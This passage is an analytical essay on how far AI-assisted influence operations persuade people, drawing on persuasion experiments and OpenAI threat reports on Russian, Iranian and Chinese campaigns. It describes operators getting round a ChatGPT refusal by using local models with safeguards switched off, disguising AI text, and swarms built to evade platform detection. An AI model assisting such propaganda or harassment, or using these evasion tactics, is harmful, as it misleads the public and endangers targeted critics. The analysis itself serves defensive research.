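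The Reddit result and Kalla's are compatible if willingness to argue matters more than disclosure, since people on r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments and Kalla's stealth group had not. If most people seldom discuss economics with a chatbot, the stealth group may also have met few of the arguments, and the one-point effect would reflect limited exposure more than the chatbot's persuasive skill. Kalla's conclusion that survey experiments probably overstate the risk holds in either case, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political debate.

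### What it costs to get a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of getting voters to pay attention to a chatbot. In their survey experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Both comparisons apply only to voters who are already paying attention.

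Chen and colleagues measured the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user made at least one statement. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If a conversation has a lasting effect of five percentage points, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. The cost per supporter fell to $53 when the researchers offered people $1 to take part, and to $48 when they recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. They estimated that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per supporter.

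The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends on how much each method's effect is assumed to shrink outside a survey. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest figure for the advertisements and made no reduction for the chatbot, as they acknowledge. With the median figure, the advertisements would cost about $7 per supporter, and the chatbot would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

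Getting many people to talk to a chatbot is a further problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, only 73 (under 1 per cent) made two or more statements to the chatbot. Text messaging might do better because the message arrives without the voter clicking on anything. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that US campaigns were trying AI texting before the 2026 midterms. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) write that covert operations reportedly hold such conversations too.

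### Combining reach and effect

A simple limit connects OpenAI's kind of evidence with the experiments:

people moved ≤ people reached × persuasion effect

The Fish Food tweets had between 57 and just over 150,000 views. Suppose every view was a different person who read the text, and each tweet was as persuasive as a GPT-3 article in Goldstein and colleagues' survey, which had an effect of 19.1 percentage points. The least-viewed tweet would then have persuaded at most about 11 people (57 × 0.191), and the most-viewed at most about 28,650 (150,000 × 0.191).

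The lower rows of the table apply the experts' discounts from Chen and colleagues' survey. Those experts were judging video advertisements, so these rows only illustrate how quickly the totals shrink.

| Assumed effect per view | 57 views | 150,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| 19.1 points (full survey effect) | 11 people | 28,650 people |
| 2.7 points (14 per cent of it) | 1 or 2 | about 4,000 |
| 0.19 points (1 per cent of it) | probably none | about 290 |

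Better writing raises these upper limits much less than a larger account does. If the tweets had been as persuasive as the real propaganda, at 23.0 points, the limits would have risen by a fifth, to 13 and 34,500. Moving the same text from the small account to the large one multiplies the limit by more than 2,600. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also note that, for online content in general, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does. This difference is the best reason to think OpenAI was right to stress distribution.

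Even 28,650 is almost certainly much too high. A view usually means that a post appeared on a screen. The viewer may have scrolled past it, seen it twice or been a bot, and some real readers will have agreed with it already. The survey participants were paid or otherwise recruited to read a whole article, and they answered questions about it minutes later. Those articles were also much longer than a tweet, at least about 150 words. On social media, the next post may contradict the tweet, and any effect the tweet has will fade.

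Goldstein and colleagues suggest that their results may be a lower bound, because newer models should write better propaganda than GPT-3 and an operator can show people many articles instead of one. Both points are fair. The survey effect is a sensible ceiling for one view of one text of that quality, but it does not cap the effect of a long campaign on people who keep seeing its material. Kalla's eight-week result is some evidence against a large build-up, though it comes from a chatbot and a single policy.

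In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence that AI is persuading people. The lack of evidence is unsurprising, since even 4,000 persuaded people, spread over several countries, would not show up in any national poll.

The calculation also gives everyone reached equal weight, so an editor who accepts a planted article counts as one person persuaded, however many readers the outlet has. None of these experiments tested AI text on editors.

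## Whether low engagement understates future risk

Nimmo found that AI had not brought operators an audience, but in May 2024 he warned reporters that influence operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them. In the NPR story that KQED carried, he also said that operators struggle unless they can put content in front of people "in a way that seems credible". If AI can make an invented journalist or institute look credible, it may therefore help with distribution.

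### The warnings

Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online propaganda, wrote *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) with Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry of OpenAI and three others before OpenAI published any cases. The paper predicted that cheap text would attract more propagandists, including firms that work for hire, and that tactics such as one-to-one chatbot conversations would become affordable. It also predicted that operations would become harder to detect, since operators would no longer need to paste the same message into many accounts.

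In June 2024, DiResta and Goldstein responded to OpenAI's first report in MIT Technology Review. They approved of its emphasis on impact, because exaggerating a foreign campaign can itself damage trust in elections. They thought AI-powered fakes had far less potential than influential real accounts, and that this was why well-resourced states such as China secretly hired the people behind those accounts. But they also thought it would be a mistake to play down the threat or do without the staff who police it, because trolls could then keep building followings and improving their distribution. They accepted OpenAI's account of why the early operations failed, and warned only that operations might not keep failing if people stopped removing them.

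DiResta and Goldstein's study of AI images on Facebook, published that August, challenges the distribution argument more directly. They examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, and found that the images had drawn hundreds of millions of engagements. One post had 40 million views. Facebook's feed showed such images to people who did not follow the pages, so AI content can reach an audience without an established following if it suits what the feed promotes. But many of the pages belonged to spammers and scammers, and political argument may not spread as well as the crowd-pleasing pictures they posted.

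A page owner could still build a following with harmless pictures and then sell the page to a propagandist. In one small example, a Facebook page used by No Bell, the Russian operation aimed at Africa, was called Farmtown5 before it became Kenya Watchtower. This suggested to OpenAI that the operators had acquired the page from an unrelated supplier.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, October 2026) describes newer cases. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to mass-produce articles. According to the article's summary, AI has raised both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but their influence on public opinion remains an open question.

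Daniel Schroeder and colleagues made a bolder forecast in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that keep stable identities, remember past exchanges and coordinate towards a shared goal. The agents would join an online community, vary their posts and adjust them according to the reactions they get. The researchers warn that a swarm could create a false consensus. Because people judge what is normal partly by what others appear to think, this could shift opinion even if no single message was persuasive. If they are right, counting likes on individual posts would miss much of the effect. The paper contains a forecast and proposed defences, but no measurements of a swarm in operation.

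Simple versions appeared within months. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. With very little human involvement, the agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts. The campaigns were crude, though US officials and security researchers called them novel. They confirm the forecast about automation but not yet the one about influence.

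### Operations outside OpenAI's view

Operators can choose from many models besides OpenAI's. The user behind No Bell asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic has disrupted Iranian attempts to use its models for propaganda and for spying on dissidents and ethnic minorities, according to *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* (Bezhan). The agents that Frenkel and colleagues describe ran on Chinese open-source models, and in most of those cases the operators had switched off the safeguards. Because anyone can download these models, no AI company can ban their users or read the prompts.

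The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, which shows that a refusal may achieve little. The user had proposed six lines of attack, including posing as foreign residents to email complaints to Japanese politicians, accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings, and stirring up anger about US tariffs. The status report the user later brought back followed nearly the same outline, leaving out only some praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. In other updates, the user claimed that one province had 300 people working on such operations and that its teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that can run on local computers.

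Hardly anyone saw the campaign. OpenAI used a hashtag mentioned in the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", to find posts on X, YouTube, Blogspot and Pixiv, a site for sharing artwork. By 28 November 2025, no version of the campaign's video on one YouTube channel had more than four views. The most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the posts on X typically had no reactions.

An operation that OpenAI can't see may therefore be failing just like the ones it can see. This is a reasonable reply, but one case is only weak support for it. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so the posts that survived may not be typical. More importantly, this user came back to ChatGPT, so the case is poor evidence about operators who never use it.

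### Harm that engagement does not record

Engagement is a bad measure of harassment because a successful campaign makes its target quieter. The same Chinese user described an attack on Hui Bo, a government critic with about 11,000 followers on X. Operators supposedly posted abuse at him, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, hoping X's automated systems would restrict him. They also claimed to have made dozens of accounts that looked like his. When OpenAI's investigators checked on 29 November 2025, X had restricted his account, and a search for his name brought up impostor accounts instead of his.

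The user's reports mention dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. The operators also claimed to have used more than 50 fake profiles against another account and to have sent it terrorist images by direct message. These tactics don't need an audience, so low view counts don't measure the harm to the people targeted.

Much of this evidence comes from the operators, who were reporting to their own side and may have exaggerated. OpenAI could not confirm that they had sent the complaints about Hui Bo, and he was still active at the end of November. AI's part in the harassment is unclear. The user mentioned AI-generated screenshots as fake evidence for some complaints, but US prosecutors had accused Chinese officers of similar harassment in 2023, and insults and false complaints don't require a language model. The case is strong evidence that engagement misses some harms,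 but much weaker evidence that AI has made them worse.

Credibility is harder to measure because an operation may build it long before using it. The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found at least three of its current and former experts on the list, none of whom had heard of the institute.

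The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the website. Those posts typically got few views, although related Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI thought the campaign mattered more for what the operators had built than for the audience they had reached. A reporter looking for a source to quote, or an official looking for a country ranking, might trust such an institute without having seen its posts.

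This supports DiResta and Goldstein's concern about letting operators build up their assets. But the operators did most of the building without ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, which was already free before generative AI. They had credited one paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science, and an editor who looked up the professor could have spotted the fraud in minutes.

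Patience does not guarantee success either. In 2025, OpenAI noted that Stop News, a Russian operation it had followed since 2024, published promotional articles that listed its brand next to legitimate news outlets, probably to look credible by association. Its following on X remained tiny. An operation with little engagement may be preparing for something bigger or may just be doing badly, and view counts alone are not enough to tell which.

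### Whether operators will improve

Operators learn over time. In 2024, some of them published ChatGPT's refusal messages by mistake. By late 2025, users in No Bell and Trolling Stone were trying to remove em dashes, which readers had come to associate with AI text. No Bell's user also asked for the style of a human journalist. After a few weeks, the Takaichi campaign replaced its hashtag with a more idiomatic Japanese version.

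These improvements were mostly in how operations disguised themselves, and they were uneven. A news website in Ghana ran a No Bell article left garbled after someone deleted its dashes. The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but one of the related Telegram channels, posing as American, promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

Better models could help influence operations in ways that better disguise does not. For example, agents make it cheaper to run many persuasive conversations at once, though each conversation still needs someone willing to take part. Likewise, cheaper articles do not create more space on a newspaper's opinion page. If every operator can write well, more competent material may just compete for the same attention from editors and readers. The Facebook image study is the main reason to doubt this argument,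 because Facebook's feed gave the images their audience.

Defenders gain from AI too, though this depends on the model an operator picks. Starting from a few social media posts, investigators used ChatGPT records to uncover the whole Burke Institute operation. OpenAI would have no such records for an agent running on a downloaded model. Social media companies can still look for accounts that behave alike, but Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their behaviour to evade that method. Whether AI helps operators or defenders more probably depends more on the platforms than on OpenAI.

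### Dark Clark

The operation that OpenAI put in Category 5 in October 2026 is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that AI-assisted campaigns would stay small. Its operators worked from Russia and targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They claimed that in May 2026 they posed by email as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, who led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

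According to the operators' reports, some schools complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian outlet, Extra, reported on one such event. The story then reached Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament responded to a news report by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera, as described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). That response raised the operation to Category 5.

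The reach of this story supports DiResta and Nimmo. Two years of mostly low ratings did not predict that an operation would soon provoke a European politician, and OpenAI was the first to publicly attribute some of these campaigns to Russia. The method supports OpenAI's view of AI, because a person could have written the email in a few minutes. The operators also needed a false email address, a teacher who trusted it, and newspapers on two continents that were interested in the result.

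Besides writing reports to their superiors, which had no effect on the public, the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some of these fakes circulated online, and some of the false stories drew enough attention that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. This is the best evidence in the case that AI added to the harm, but the fakes were not the reason for the operation's rating.

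The most elaborate part of the operation was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and relied on human researchers. The operators used an invented manager called Mia Clark to hire local staff, pay their salaries and direct their work. According to Lautman, the centre produced more than 60 articles, many with original research. OpenAI found no sign that the staff knew who employed them. A front like this is more convincing than the Burke Institute's copied papers, but it requires paying for human work that AI was supposed to make unnecessary. NPR notes that OpenAI compared the centre to a fake news outlet linked to the Internet Research Agency in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

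OpenAI warned against believing the operators' claims of success, since they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. That warning also applies to the Category 5 rating. The Peruvian and Polish articles are public, but the claim that Russian emails set off the school events comes largely from the operators' own reports, though OpenAI evidently found it believable. The rating also depends on one politician, who may have needed little encouragement, and there is no evidence that the episode changed anyone's view of Ukraine.

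The operators' reports to their superiors exposed the operation. Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught". That counts in favour of the defenders, but only because the operators chose a model whose owner was monitoring its use. If they had written the reports with their own model, the school story might still look like a local controversy.

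### Bogus Bylines

AI was more central to the Iranian operation in the same report. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, including republished ones, in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized.

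Operations in OpenAI's earlier cases had also placed articles this way. Trolling Stone, a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, got some of its articles onto regional news sites there, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. No Bell invented "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen, and OpenAI found his name on 53 articles. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. Both operations did poorly on social media and got their ratings only because of their articles on news sites.

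Bogus Bylines showed the same pattern within a single operation. The operators who used ChatGPT to produce articles also used it to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4. Since the operators and the tool were the same, the difference points to distribution as the cause. But the comparison is imperfect, because articles and comments are different products and the scale awards a 4 for getting into mainstream media. The same circularity affects OpenAI's wider finding from 30 operations that operations tend to reach further when they get content into real media.

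Linvill thinks AI did more here than save time. He told NPR that it gave the operators language that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. This is the clearest claim by an outside expert that AI helped an operation get distribution. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The two views are closer than they sound, because AI can make an old method available to people who previously lacked the English for it.

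The volume of articles fits Linvill's explanation. Nearly 100 in about 15 months is six or seven a month, which one fluent writer could manage without AI. The operators probably lacked such a writer. If so, AI mattered because it improved the writing, and the usual observation that operators already have more text than they can distribute doesn't apply.

The quality of the writing would have mattered more at some outlets than at others. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News figures cited by NPR. Polished English could well have helped there. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one of the invented authors, Ervin B. Hoskins, also had a column in a small Florida newspaper. But Hoskins's posts on Daily Kos, a progressive US site, appeared in a community section that staff do not review before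 publication, so they did not need AI to get past an editor. The garbled No Bell article in Ghana suggests that some news sites will publish almost anything.

A proper test of Linvill's claim would require sending editors comparable pitches with and without AI polish, or finding out what the same operators submitted before they had ChatGPT. Neither kind of evidence is public, and neither is the number of people who read the articles. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but most of them may never have seen the articles.
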